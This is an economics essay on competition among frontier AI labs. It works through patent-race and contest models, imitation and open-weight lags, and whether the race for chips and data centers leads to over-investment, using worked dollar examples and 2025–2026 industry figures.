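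Suppose that, after about a year of work, a lab has enough experience to expect a profit from continuing, even if its rival continues too. A lab that starts a day early reaches that point a day early. From then on it will never quit, so the other lab can expect only a loss and has to quit. Both labs can work this out in advance, so the second never starts. It stays out because it can never become the favorite, even though discovery is partly luck and it would have had almost as good a chance of winning.

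The result does not hold if the follower can overtake, or leapfrog, the leader. That can happen when research has several steps, because a lab that is behind on the first step may get lucky and finish it first. It can also happen when labs learn of each other's progress only after a delay.

Suppose two labs are competing for a $100 billion prize. Each quarter, a lab can advance one step for $8 billion or two steps for $20 billion, and it sees its rival's progress only when the quarter ends. If both labs finish in the same quarter, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

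When both labs have one step left, both sprint, and each expects $30 billion. When the leader has one step left and the follower two, the follower quits 76% of the time and sprints the rest of the time. Because the follower might sprint, the leader sprints 60% of the time. The leader expects $80 billion and the follower expects nothing. Leading by one step instead of being tied is therefore worth $50 billion, half the prize. A lab two steps behind quits at once, because even a successful sprint would only bring it within one step, where it still expects nothing.

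In the model, equal labs in longer races spend heavily at the start, until one gets ahead and the other drops out. On average, this early spending equals the entire profit the survivor will earn. As the reporting delay approaches zero, even the smallest lead is enough to end the race.

### A two-step race, solved backwards

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, describes a model developed with Christopher Harris in which luck plays no part and the rivals take turns to move. One rival usually gives up at or near the start. Whether a rival is far enough ahead to make the other give up depends on each side's distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it works. A lab that is further from the finish can therefore make the leader quit if everyone knows that the lab values the prize much more.

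Vickers then put luck back in. In the version below, scaled to dollars, two labs must each complete two steps, and the first to do so wins $100 billion. A lab that spends *x* billion dollars a year completes its current step at a hazard rate of 0.2√*x*. Each lab sees when the other finishes a step, and there is no discounting. As in the pay-as-you-go patent race, a lab raises its spending until the last dollar brings back a dollar, which here means

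*x* = (gain from finishing the step)² / 100.

The gain is the increase in the lab's expected profit, so the race has to be solved from the end.

When both labs are one step from the finish, each has an even chance of winning $100 billion, which is worth $50 billion. Each spends $16.7 billion on average before the race ends, so its expected payoff is $33.3 billion. Winning would raise that payoff by $66.7 billion, and with this gain the formula gives spending of $44.4 billion a year.

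Suppose that only one lab has finished its first step. The leader wins $100 billion if it succeeds next, whereas the follower would only draw level, a position worth $33.3 billion. Solving the two labs' conditions together gives the middle row of the table. The first row, where the labs start level, follows in the same way, because the first success makes one lab the leader and the other the follower. The table's amounts are in billions of dollars.

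| State of the race | Spending per year | Expected profit from here |
|---|---|---|
| Level, two steps left | 12.9 each | 26.2 each |
| One lab a step ahead | Leader 14.4, follower 6.3 | Leader 62.1, follower 8.3 |
| Level, one step left | 44.4 each | 33.3 each |

The leader spends more than twice as much as the follower and wins about 80% of the time. The follower spends less because catching up would only take it into the most expensive part of the race. Economists call this the discouragement effect. If the follower catches up, the leader triples its spending and the follower increases its own sevenfold.

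A wider gap discourages both labs. Vickers also solved a tug-of-war, in which the prize goes to the first side to get a set number of steps ahead. A leader one step ahead spends as much as it did when level, while the follower spends a quarter as much. When the gap is two steps, the leader spends a quarter of what it spent when level, and the follower less than 2%. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, likewise found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap closes, although in the second of their two models this holds only under certain conditions. The leader in the tug-of-war slackens in large part because the model has no discounting. A lab that loses money with every month of delay would have a reason to keep spending even with no rival close behind.

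*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) added discounting and a fixed cost of staying in the race. The leader still outspends the follower, and both still speed up if the follower draws level, but the follower may now quit. In the two-step example, suppose each lab must also pay $9 billion a year to remain active. Drawing level would be worth about $29 billion, less than the average cost of getting there, so a lab that fell a step behind would quit.

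Competition then concentrates on the first step, where each lab spends $36.5 billion a year instead of $12.9 billion. The lab that wins that step then cuts its spending to $18 billion a year. Total spending averages 65% of the prize, compared with 48% without the fixed cost. An industry can therefore spend more when followers drop out early than when they keep competing.

Leaders don't necessarily outspend followers. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) discusses simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a firm's accumulated knowledge can produce a discovery even if the firm cuts its current spending. The leader can then spend less while the follower spends more to catch up. In AI, this seems more likely to apply to skills that staff carry from one project to the next than to training runs, which produce nothing unless the lab pays for the computing power.

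### Does an incumbent fight harder than a newcomer?

A lab that already earns a profit could lose some of it to a newcomer, but it also gains less than the newcomer would from building a better model. Suppose an incumbent's current model is worth $80 billion in future profit and a better one would raise that to $100 billion. If a newcomer built the better model instead, competition would leave the newcomer with $40 billion and the incumbent with $30 billion.

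Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has a weak incentive to innovate because the new profit replaces profit it already has. Economists call this the replacement effect. In this example, the incumbent would gain $20 billion, half as much as the newcomer.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that this assumes the incumbent's old profit is safe. If the newcomer will build the model unless the incumbent does, the incumbent earns $100 billion by building it first and $30 billion otherwise. It would therefore pay up to $70 billion to be first, while the newcomer would pay at most $40 billion. The incumbent outbids the newcomer because one monopolist earns more than two competitors combined.

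Jennifer Reinganum replied in 1983 that spending more doesn't guarantee success. Until somebody succeeds, the incumbent goes on collecting its old profit, so it has less reason to hurry than a challenger does. This reversal of the incumbent's advantage is clearest for a drastic innovation, one so good that the old product can't compete with it. Whoever wins then gets the full $100 billion, so the incumbent no longer has more reason than a challenger to bid high.

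This matters more when the discovery is likely to take longer. One example is a one-step race with the same hazard rates as before and a 10% discount rate, in which the incumbent earns $8 billion a year until someone wins. If the innovation is drastic, the newcomer spends $45.6 billion a year and the incumbent $42.5 billion, so their chances of winning are nearly equal. The race lasts only about four and a half months on average, so the incumbent earns little of its old profit before it ends. If research were 40 times as expensive, the average wait would be 16 years and the newcomer would outspend the incumbent by more than four to one.

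If the innovation isn't drastic, and the profits after it are those in the first example, the incumbent spends $16 billion a year and the newcomer $9 billion. Gilbert and Newbery's conclusion still holds here, even though luck helps decide the winner. The dispute therefore depends mainly on what one assumes the incumbent would keep by holding back. The incumbent spends more than the newcomer if a rival is about to take much of its profit and winning would prevent that. The newcomer spends more if the incumbent's old profit would last for years, or if the new product will wipe out the old one whoever wins.

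Vickers shows that pre-emption also gets expensive when a market has several entry routes, because the incumbent must outbid the newcomer on every route, while the newcomer needs only one. In the example, keeping the newcomer out saves the incumbent $70 billion. Blocking one route costs $40 billion, but blocking two costs $80 billion, so with two routes the incumbent would do better to let the newcomer in. A would-be AI lab can hire a rival's researchers, build on an open model or try a different training method, so it seems unlikely that any leader could block every route. With several incumbents, each would also prefer that another pay to keep newcomers out.

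The best evidence on which force is stronger comes from another industry. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2011) studied makers of hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998, as the industry moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Incumbents switched later than newcomers, although innovation cost them less and they had strong reasons to pre-empt. Igami estimated a model of the firms' decisions and simulated what they would have done if they had ignored each incentive in turn. The replacement effect explained at least 51% of the incumbents' delay.

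AI labs seem less patient than a secure monopolist would be. A monopolist might have delayed a release like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which mostly replaced Anthropic's own previous model, but Anthropic faced competitors.

### When to buy chips and power

Labs also have to decide when to commit money to chips, buildings and electricity. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies this kind of choice for two firms adopting a technology that gets cheaper over time.

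Suppose the ideal date for the first of two labs to open a huge data center is January 2029. Going first on that date would be worth $40 billion, and going second, some time later, would be worth $10 billion. Each month earlier costs the first lab $2.5 billion. Neither lab can safely wait until January 2029, because the other would open in December 2028, and the same reasoning applies to December. The opening date keeps moving earlier until January 2028, when going first is also worth only $10 billion because opening a year early has used up the first lab's whole $30 billion advantage.

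Fudenberg and Tirole found that when two firms are deciding when to adopt a new technology, the threat of pre-emption equalizes their payoffs, but that this result doesn't extend to three or more firms. If going first brings only a small advantage, two firms may both wait and adopt together at a later date.

Waiting has value when demand is uncertain. Suppose a data center costs $30 billion and will be worth either $60 billion or $20 billion, with equal probability. Building now earns $10 billion on average. A lab that waits a year to find out, and builds only if the data center will be worth $60 billion, earns $15 billion on average (ignoring discounting). But if there is more than a one-in-three chance that a rival takes the opportunity during that year, building now earns more on average.

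Helen Weeds (2002) combined the two forces in a model of research where the value of the prize rises and falls unpredictably and the first firm to start may not be the first to succeed. Depending on the model's parameters, either one firm rushes in ahead of the other, or both wait longer than a firm with no rival would, because each knows that starting would set off a race. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, found a similar split in a growing market where one firm innovates and the other imitates. The firms may race to be first or try to outwait each other. Very uncertain demand makes the waiting game more likely, and the firms' combined value is highest when they neither race nor try to outwait each other.

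Buying chips early is expensive. If chips lose about a third of their value each year, a lab that buys $30 billion worth a year too soon gives up about $10 billion. That can still be worthwhile if supply is so tight that the purchase leaves a rival short, but it won't pre-empt anyone when chips are plentiful. Owning chips is also a weak signal that a lab will stay in the race, because the lab can rent them out. A site with a large power connection is probably better for pre-empting rivals, since it keeps its value for longer and they can't quickly build another.

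An early lead in computing power discouraged some rivals but did not close off other ways to compete. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* describes a time when high costs had reduced the field to five "finalists": Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Within a year, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek had joined the race, claiming an edge in talent instead of computing power.

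### Who has led since 2025

Competition among the top labs has looked much more like a level race than pre-emption. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, each of the three leading American labs held the top score within about a year. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the record from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, by 154 points to 151. By the following autumn, OpenAI held it again with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, then scored 174, and on November 17 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

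The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a lead of three to five points equals roughly three to four months of progress. The true gaps may be even smaller. OpenAI can't have trained GPT-6.2 Astra in the eight days after Anthropic's release, so it must have been close behind or level all along. The index covers only released models, and labs see little of what their rivals are still training. In the model with delayed information, this limited view of rivals' progress keeps a follower in the race.

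Rapidly growing training budgets also fit a level race, but they are weaker evidence, because budgets would also grow if labs came to expect a larger prize. A better test is whether a lab that falls behind cuts back or leaves, as it should under pre-emption. Meta's models had fallen behind the leaders' by 2025, but it bought 49% of the data company Scale and hired its chief executive to run a new AI lab. Sequoia Capital reports that pay packages for the most sought-after researchers reached tens of millions of dollars and sometimes far more. Meta could fund its spending from its large advertising business. A start-up in the same position might well have quit, so pre-emption could still be keeping smaller firms out even though the race looks open among the largest firms.

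## Imitation and successive model generations: how long a lead pays

A lab that falls behind may be able to copy the leader, and the faster it can do so, the less the lead is worth. Suppose that having the best AI model brings in an extra $40 billion of profit a year. If rivals catch up after three months, first place is worth $10 billion. If they take 18 months, it's worth $60 billion. (Discounting at 10% a year would trim these figures to $9.9 billion and $55.7 billion, so it's simpler to ignore it.)

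In a proportional contest with *r* = 1, each of two labs spends a quarter of the prize, which is $2.5 billion in the first case and $15 billion in the second. With four labs, each spends $1.9 billion and $11.25 billion, respectively. A forecaster who knew exactly how much more the best model earned could still get training budgets wrong by a factor of six.

Annual spending also depends on why the lead ends. If two labs compete in a new contest every three months, each spends $2.5 billion per contest, or $10 billion a year. With a contest every 18 months, each spends $15 billion per contest, which is also $10 billion a year. Faster generations therefore don't reduce annual spending in this model, but free copying does. If the labs compete every 18 months and the loser can copy the winner's model after three months, each lab spends only $2.5 billion per contest, or $1.7 billion a year.

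### When labs would rather be second

Cheap copying can turn a race into a waiting game, in which each lab wants another to go first. The economist Partha Dasgupta contrasted the two in *Patents, Priority and Imitation or, the Economics of Races and Waiting Games* (1988).

For example, suppose that a new kind of model costs $20 billion to develop and $5 billion to copy. Once two labs have it, it's worth $30 billion to each, and until then the first lab earns an extra $40 billion a year. With an 18-month lead, the first lab nets $70 billion and the second nets $25 billion, so the labs race. With a three-month lead, the first lab nets only $20 billion, so both labs would rather be second. Going first and going second are equally profitable when the lead is four and a half months.

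At a 10% discount rate, waiting costs a lab about $2 billion a year. Waiting is worthwhile only if the other lab has at least a 40% chance per year of going first, which would earn the waiting lab an extra $5 billion. If each lab starts at this hazard rate, an average of 15 months passes before either begins, even though going first would have been profitable from the start. If copying cost $1 billion, the average delay would be 27 months.

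Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, found that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult. Expensive copying can also reduce firms' profits, so in a model by Billette de Villemeur and colleagues, firms do best when they neither race nor wait. In a race, each expects only a follower's profit, which falls as copying gets more expensive. In a waiting game, each expects the first mover's profit, which rises with the cost of copying because the follower arrives later.

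Their main example is medicine. Rivals can copy most drugs fairly easily, but copying a vaccine requires production details that the finished product doesn't reveal. A closed AI model is somewhere in between, because rivals can't see how the lab trained it but can learn from its answers.

Innovators can also make copying harder. Emeric Henry modeled firms that invest in making their products hard to reverse-engineer, and found that the most profitable protection is generally expensive and doesn't work very well. It only has to slow imitators down. Patents can also help. Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar found that patents encourage experimentation and reduce delays.

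In *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development*, Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2019) expect a waiting game when demand is growing fast and is very uncertain. Demand for AI meets both conditions, yet the leading labs aren't waiting for one another. One likely reason is that copying a frontier model is still slow and expensive for most of them.

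### How followers catch up

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) examines whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

A trailing lab can do its own research, the only one of the three routes that could take it past the leaders. But testing new ideas takes computing power, and the leaders have more of it and can pay researchers more.

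A follower can also copy other labs' ideas, which saves it the cost of finding them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But even a follower that knew exactly what to do would need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders can copy followers too, especially those that publish their models.

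The third route is to train on the answers of a rival's model, which is often called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. A smaller model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 scored 62% on a set of difficult science questions, and a much smaller one scored 34%, compared with 71.5% for R1 itself. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. A leader could block this route by not releasing its best model, but it would then lose the sales that made the lead valuable.

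Copying could get much cheaper relative to leading. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* describes a scenario in which the cost of a frontier training run rises from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030, while the cost of matching the previous frontier falls towards $5 million. These costs would make a waiting game likely if the copy were as good as the original. A copy of the previous generation hurts the leader less, because customers who need the newest model stay with the leader.

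### The lag in days

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to track. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If a lead earns $40 billion a year, 93 days are worth $10.2 billion and 177 days $19.4 billion.

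The lag shows no clear sign of disappearing. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Jamie Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted that open models would reach the frontier on a date that turned out to be the day of Raschka's measurement.

The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* gives 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions are harder for labs to train for. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind in July 2024, but by SemiAnalysis's measure it was the first open model to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was then more than a year old.

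None of these figures measures exactly how long a lead stays profitable. Closed rivals often catch up sooner than open ones, as OpenAI did within about a week of Anthropic's release in November. Followers can also push prices down before they catch up. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on a widely used index, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5. But customers who are slow to switch keep paying the leader after its advantage has gone.

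A leader can also stay ahead by releasing a better model, but that means paying for another generation. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

### Races that start again

Christopher Harris and John Vickers, who had earlier modeled races with a finish line, joined Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt in 2001 to model one that continues indefinitely. In their step-by-step model, a follower has to catch up with the leader before it can overtake. Rivals that are level have a strong reason to invest, because getting a step ahead frees them from competing on price.

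The example below is a simplified version. A lab that is one step ahead earns an extra $40 billion a year, and level labs earn nothing extra. As in the two-step race, a lab that spends *x* billion dollars a year completes a step at a hazard rate of 0.2√*x*. A lab can't get more than one step ahead, so the leader stops investing until its rival catches up. The follower can catch up by investing or by copying the leader for free, which happens at a hazard rate of *d*.

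Let *a* be what a lab gains by moving from level to ahead. Subtracting the value of being level from the value of leading, at a 10% discount rate, gives

*a*²/100 + (0.1 + *d*)*a* = 40,

and each level lab spends *a*²/100 a year. The table shows the results, with spending in billions of dollars a year.

| Average time to copy for free | Each level lab spends | Follower spends | Average lead | Steps per decade | Average total spending |
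|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 34.2 | 5.2 | 26 months | 3.8 | 15.5 |
| 18 months | 12.7 | 0.7 | 14 months | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| 12 months | 8.3 | 0.2 | 11 months | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| 3 months | 0.9 | Almost nothing | 3 months | 3.5 | 1.7 |

When free copying takes a year, the labs spend about half as much as they do without copying, yet the frontier advances almost 50% faster. The frontier moves faster because the labs are level about half the time instead of a sixth of the time, and level labs do nearly all the investing. When copying takes only three months, a lead is worth so little that progress slows again. Aghion and his co-authors also found that a little imitation usually speeds up growth and too much slows it down. In 2005, Aghion and another group found a similar pattern in data on British companies, where innovation rose and then fell as competition increased.

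Real leaders don't stop and wait. In Johannes Hörner's 2004 model of a perpetual race, a leader can get several steps ahead and may keep investing to widen its lead. That model fits the frontier labs better, so the table probably understates what a leader spends.

### When a rival's progress makes a model worth less

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, modeled AI labs whose customers compare them on price and capability. If prices are equal, each lab's market share follows Tullock's formula, with its model's capability, *K*, in place of spending and an exponent of 2.5 in place of *r*. If four labs start with equal capability and three of them improve by 10% while the fourth doesn't improve, the fourth lab's share falls from 25% to about 21%.

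Zhang and Zhang's first result is that a rival's progress lowers the value of a lab's own capability, meaning what a little more capability would add to the lab's worth. This value is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*)/*K*, where *s* is the lab's market share and *K* is its capability. A rival's progress reduces *s*, which also reduces *s*(1 − *s*) if the lab has less than half the market. But if a dominant lab's share drops from 70% to 60%, *s*(1 − *s*) rises from 0.21 to 0.24, so the lab has more to gain from improving its model even though its business is worth less. They state the result for all labs, but their proof sketch covers only those with less than half the market.

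They also show that a leader that stops investing loses value as the frontier advances, which they call the Red Queen effect. This follows almost directly from their assumption that a model's value depends on how it compares with others. The speed of the loss is much less certain. With four labs and a frontier that advances 10% a year, their formula gives a loss of about 36% a year, but their simulation uses a smaller coefficient and gives 23%.

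A better model attracts more users, whose feedback helps the lab improve it further. Zhang and Zhang divide the rate at which labs turn usage into useful data by the rate at which that data goes out of date. Their boldest claim is that small leads fade when this ratio is below some threshold, while above it the market tips to a single firm.

The derivation only covers small leads between nearly equal labs, so at most it shows that a lead begins to grow, not that it ends in monopoly. More fundamentally, the ratio cancels out of Zhang and Zhang's condition in the steady state they assume, so the condition can't provide a threshold for it. The extra losses of labs that fall behind should make the market less even, and removing them stabilizes the market in Zhang and Zhang's own simulations, but they count these losses as a force that keeps the market even.

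Their threshold of about 1.5 comes from those simulations, in which four labs competed for 20 simulated years, one starting with 10% more data. That lab's lead faded below the threshold, but above it the lab took the whole market. In another run, a lab that raised its investment by 50% had nearly all the customers within five years, and each 1% improvement in its model cut the value of its rivals' capability by 2.4%. These figures depend on parameters that Zhang and Zhang chose, and some of the figures are inconsistent with each other. For example, a leader that stopped investing lost almost its entire 25% market share in three years, but at the reported rate of decline it would still have had about 12%.

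Real labs may not learn enough from their users for this to happen. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that corporate customers usually keep their own data and forbid labs to train on it. They also note that Google had far more search data than Microsoft, while the gap in scale between frontier labs and open-weight models is much smaller. They accept that coding could be an exception. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback.

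### Permanent leads and the case of EMI

A lead could also last because it helps a lab fund or carry out the next round of research. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) uses the title phrase for an early lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer catch up.

The model describes two competing economies, not companies. Suppose the gap in the quality of their AI and the gap in how much they use it would each shrink by 20% a year on its own. Better AI encourages more use, and more use brings experience that improves the AI. If each gap adds 30% of its size to the other every year, both grow by about 10% a year, but if each adds only 10%, both still shrink. A lead can therefore become permanent even if AI never speeds up its own development.

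Sytsma simulated initial leads of between 3 and 24 months. The length of the lead hardly affected whether the follower eventually caught up, which it did in 20–24% of runs, but it had a larger effect on how extreme the gap became. When investment adjusted quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month lead and 62% with a two-year lead. About 96% of these extreme gaps involved self-reinforcing AI progress.

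These percentages come from runs whose parameters Sytsma drew evenly from wide ranges, so they aren't forecasts. More than 60% of the range for AI's effect on its own progress was positive, which built self-reinforcing progress into most of the runs.

The leading lab could gain a similar advantage by using its best models for research. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. A lab with more computing power can run more of these models as researchers, so its lead could widen even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

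Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect leads to be short. They argue that a business can change AI suppliers by altering a setting, and that cheap open models limit what the leaders can charge. They compare the labs to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979, but by their account EMI needed rescuing by 1980 because it had put all its revenue from the scanner into staying ahead.

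One company's failure is weak evidence, but the argument is a problem for Amodei's prediction that labs will become profitable once training costs stop growing so quickly. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect rivals to catch up when the leaders slow down, which would shrink profit margins just as training gets more affordable.

Even a small chance of a permanent lead can affect a lab's budget. At a 10% discount rate, an extra $40 billion a year forever is worth $400 billion. If there is a 10% chance of that and a 90% chance of a three-month lead, the expected prize is $49 billion. Each of two labs then spends $12.25 billion, compared with $2.5 billion if the lead were certain to last three months. If the lead does last only three months, the labs will have spent a total of $24.5 billion on a prize worth $10 billion.

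## Whether the race produces too much investment for society

Whether the investment is too much for society depends on how much the last dollar spent adds to the total gain, whoever receives it. If two labs spend $24.5 billion on a prize that turns out to be worth $10 billion, their shareholders have lost money, but society may still have gained if customers benefited enough from the new models. A race can also be profitable for the labs and bad for society if most of the winner's profit comes from business stealing.

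### The argument for over-investment

*The AI investment race* (2026), by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul and published by the Bank for International Settlements, models the AI boom as a contest in which firms compete for a few dominant positions in a winner-take-most market. As in a patent race, each firm ignores what its rivals lose when it invests more, so in the model the firms together invest more than the technology's benefits to society justify.

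Firms spend less in total when they compete for a few dominant positions instead of one. Suppose six firms compete for three positions worth $100 billion each, and Tullock's formula with *r* = 1 determines the winners one at a time. The firms spend a total of $185 billion, which is less than the $250 billion they would spend if one winner took all $300 billion, but still a lot to spend on deciding which three firms get the positions.

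Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model to company accounts and disclosed deals. In what the published summary calls a conservative baseline, investment in the model is around 1.5 times the efficient level. It rises to around three times that level when demand is less elastic, so that customers buy little more when prices fall. New capacity then does more to move customers between firms and less to enlarge the market.

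Most of the investment comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) added up the capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
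| Capital expenditure, $ billions | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. The AI spending totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. They leave out xAI and four specialist data-center companies, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025.

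If the 2026 figure is 1.5 times the efficient level, about $250 billion of it is excess. If it's three times that level, the excess is about $500 billion.

The BIS model covers data-center capital, and training is only one use for a data center, so neither number is an estimate of how much labs overspend on training. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on all its R&D in 2025, equal to 5% of what the five hyperscalers invested that year. The excess could well be larger for training, because a lab can't resell the computing time that a failed model used, but the BIS model doesn't test this.

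### Debt, early commitments and busts

The hyperscalers used to pay for their data centers mostly out of profits, but *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes a shift towards debt. The five companies issued $121 billion of debt in 2025, four times their yearly average over the previous five years, according to Bank of America (cited in Fortune, 2026). *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI firms more broadly raised $243 billion through bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. These firms also owed $200 billion to private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system.

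Debt matters in the BIS model because AI hardware is specialized. Suppose a firm buys $30 billion of chips and borrows half the money. After a year the chips are normally worth about $20 billion, so if only this firm gets into trouble, it can sell them and repay its lenders. But if demand for AI disappoints, the most likely buyers are in trouble too. If the price halves, the chips sell for only $10 billion, and the lenders lose $5 billion. The sale also lowers the value of every other firm's chips, which may force more firms to sell. Economists call this a fire sale, and in the model its losses grow with the amount of debt.

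Racing also makes firms commit money before they know what demand will be. In the earlier data-center example, waiting a year was worth more than building at once unless there was a good chance a rival would take the opportunity. If several firms build early for that reason and demand turns out weak, each has a data center that cost $30 billion but is worth only $20 billion. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that rushing to get a head start makes a bust more likely, and that larger booms end in deeper busts. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* adds that shortages of chips and electricity may make this worse, because firms sign long-term contracts to secure supplies.

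Some of the money also comes from circular financing, which Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) describes as a firm funding its own customers, who then spend the money on its products. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia committed to investing up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to buying millions of Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose both an investment and a major customer. Rungcharoenkitkul's network analysis finds that one firm's failure can spread through such links, especially in more concentrated networks.

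Cloud companies' stakes in AI labs might also make the race less intense. A cloud company that owns 20% of a lab loses 20 cents for every dollar of profit it takes from that lab, so it has less reason to compete for that profit. Circular financing therefore seems more worrying as a source of financial contagion than as a cause of over-investment, unless it lets a lab spend money that independent investors would have refused to provide.

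### When AI delivers and when it disappoints

A chart in the annual report, based on the same contest model, shows the AI sector's surplus (revenue minus capital expenditure and debt service) for total commitments of between $2 trillion and $4.5 trillion over 2025–2030. In the "AI delivers" scenario, firms earn their full expected revenue. In "AI disappoints", productivity is 50% lower, some partnerships between firms dissolve and indebted firms sell assets in a fire sale. The BIS concludes that the surplus shrinks as competition drives investment up, and could turn negative in adverse scenarios.

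A race can reduce the sector's expected profit and increase its possible loss if it raises spending commitments more than revenue. Suppose the sector commits $3 trillion, expects revenue of $5 trillion and has no debt. It makes $2 trillion if revenue meets expectations, but loses $500 billion if revenue halves. If the race raises commitments to $4 trillion and expected revenue to only $5.4 trillion, the expected profit falls to $1.4 trillion and the loss if revenue halves grows to $1.3 trillion.

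The BIS chose the 50% drop to illustrate a bad outcome and gives no probability for it. The chart also measures the surplus left for firms and their investors, so it is relevant to whether the firms spend more than is good for them as a group. A sector with a negative surplus could still benefit society if its customers gained enough.

### A fixed prize and a growing one

The contest models so far mostly assume a fixed prize. If four firms spend $262.5 billion competing for a prize worth $350 billion regardless of what they spend, almost all the spending is waste, because a single firm could have won the prize by spending almost nothing. But spending on AI also improves the models and enlarges the market.

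Suppose instead that the prize grows with the four firms' total spending and equals 20 times its square root, with both amounts in billions of dollars. Doubling the spending then makes the prize about 41% larger. With *r* = 1, the firms spend $306 billion in total, and the prize is again $350 billion.

In equilibrium, the last dollar a firm spends brings in one dollar. About 86 cents of that is business taken from its three rivals. The other 14 cents is the firm's quarter of a 57-cent increase in the total prize. The rivals get the remaining 43 cents of the increase, so they lose 43 cents on net, and the sector spends a dollar to gain 57 cents.

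Now suppose that whenever the prize grows by a dollar, users also gain 75 cents in value that they don't pay for. The last dollar spent then adds 57 cents to the prize and 43 cents to users' gains, which together equal the dollar spent. The table compares the three cases, in billions of dollars.

| | Fixed prize | Growing prize | Growing prize, with gains to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 262.5 | 306.3 | 306.3 |
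| Prize | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Gains to users | 0 | 0 | 262.5 |
| Society's gain after costs | 87.5 | 43.8 | 306.3 |
| Best total spending for society | Almost nothing | 100 | 306.3 |
| Society's gain at that level | 350 | 100 | 306.3 |

The firms have the same market shares and revenue in all three cases, but the race wastes $262.5 billion in the first case and nothing in the third. If users gained a dollar for every dollar of the prize, the firms would spend too little, because the best total spending would be $400 billion.

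There is a simple rule for when firms spend more than is good for them jointly. Let *m* be the percentage by which the prize grows when total spending rises by 1%. If one of *n* equal firms raises its budget by 1%, its revenue rises by *r*(*n* − 1)/*n* percent because its share grows, and by another *m*/*n* percent because the prize does. In equilibrium, total spending is therefore this share of the prize:

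(*r*(*n* − 1) + *m*) / *n*.

The best share for the firms jointly is *m*, so they overspend when *r* is greater than *m*, which happens when extra money does more to move customers between firms than to enlarge the market.

In the growing-prize example without gains to users, *r* is 1 and *m* is 0.5, and the firms spend about three times the efficient amount. If *m* were 0.25, they would spend 4.8 times the efficient amount. This fits the BIS finding that over-investment is greater when demand is less elastic. Matching the BIS baseline of 1.5 times would require an *r* of about 0.65, but the BIS model is too different for this to be an estimate of *r*.

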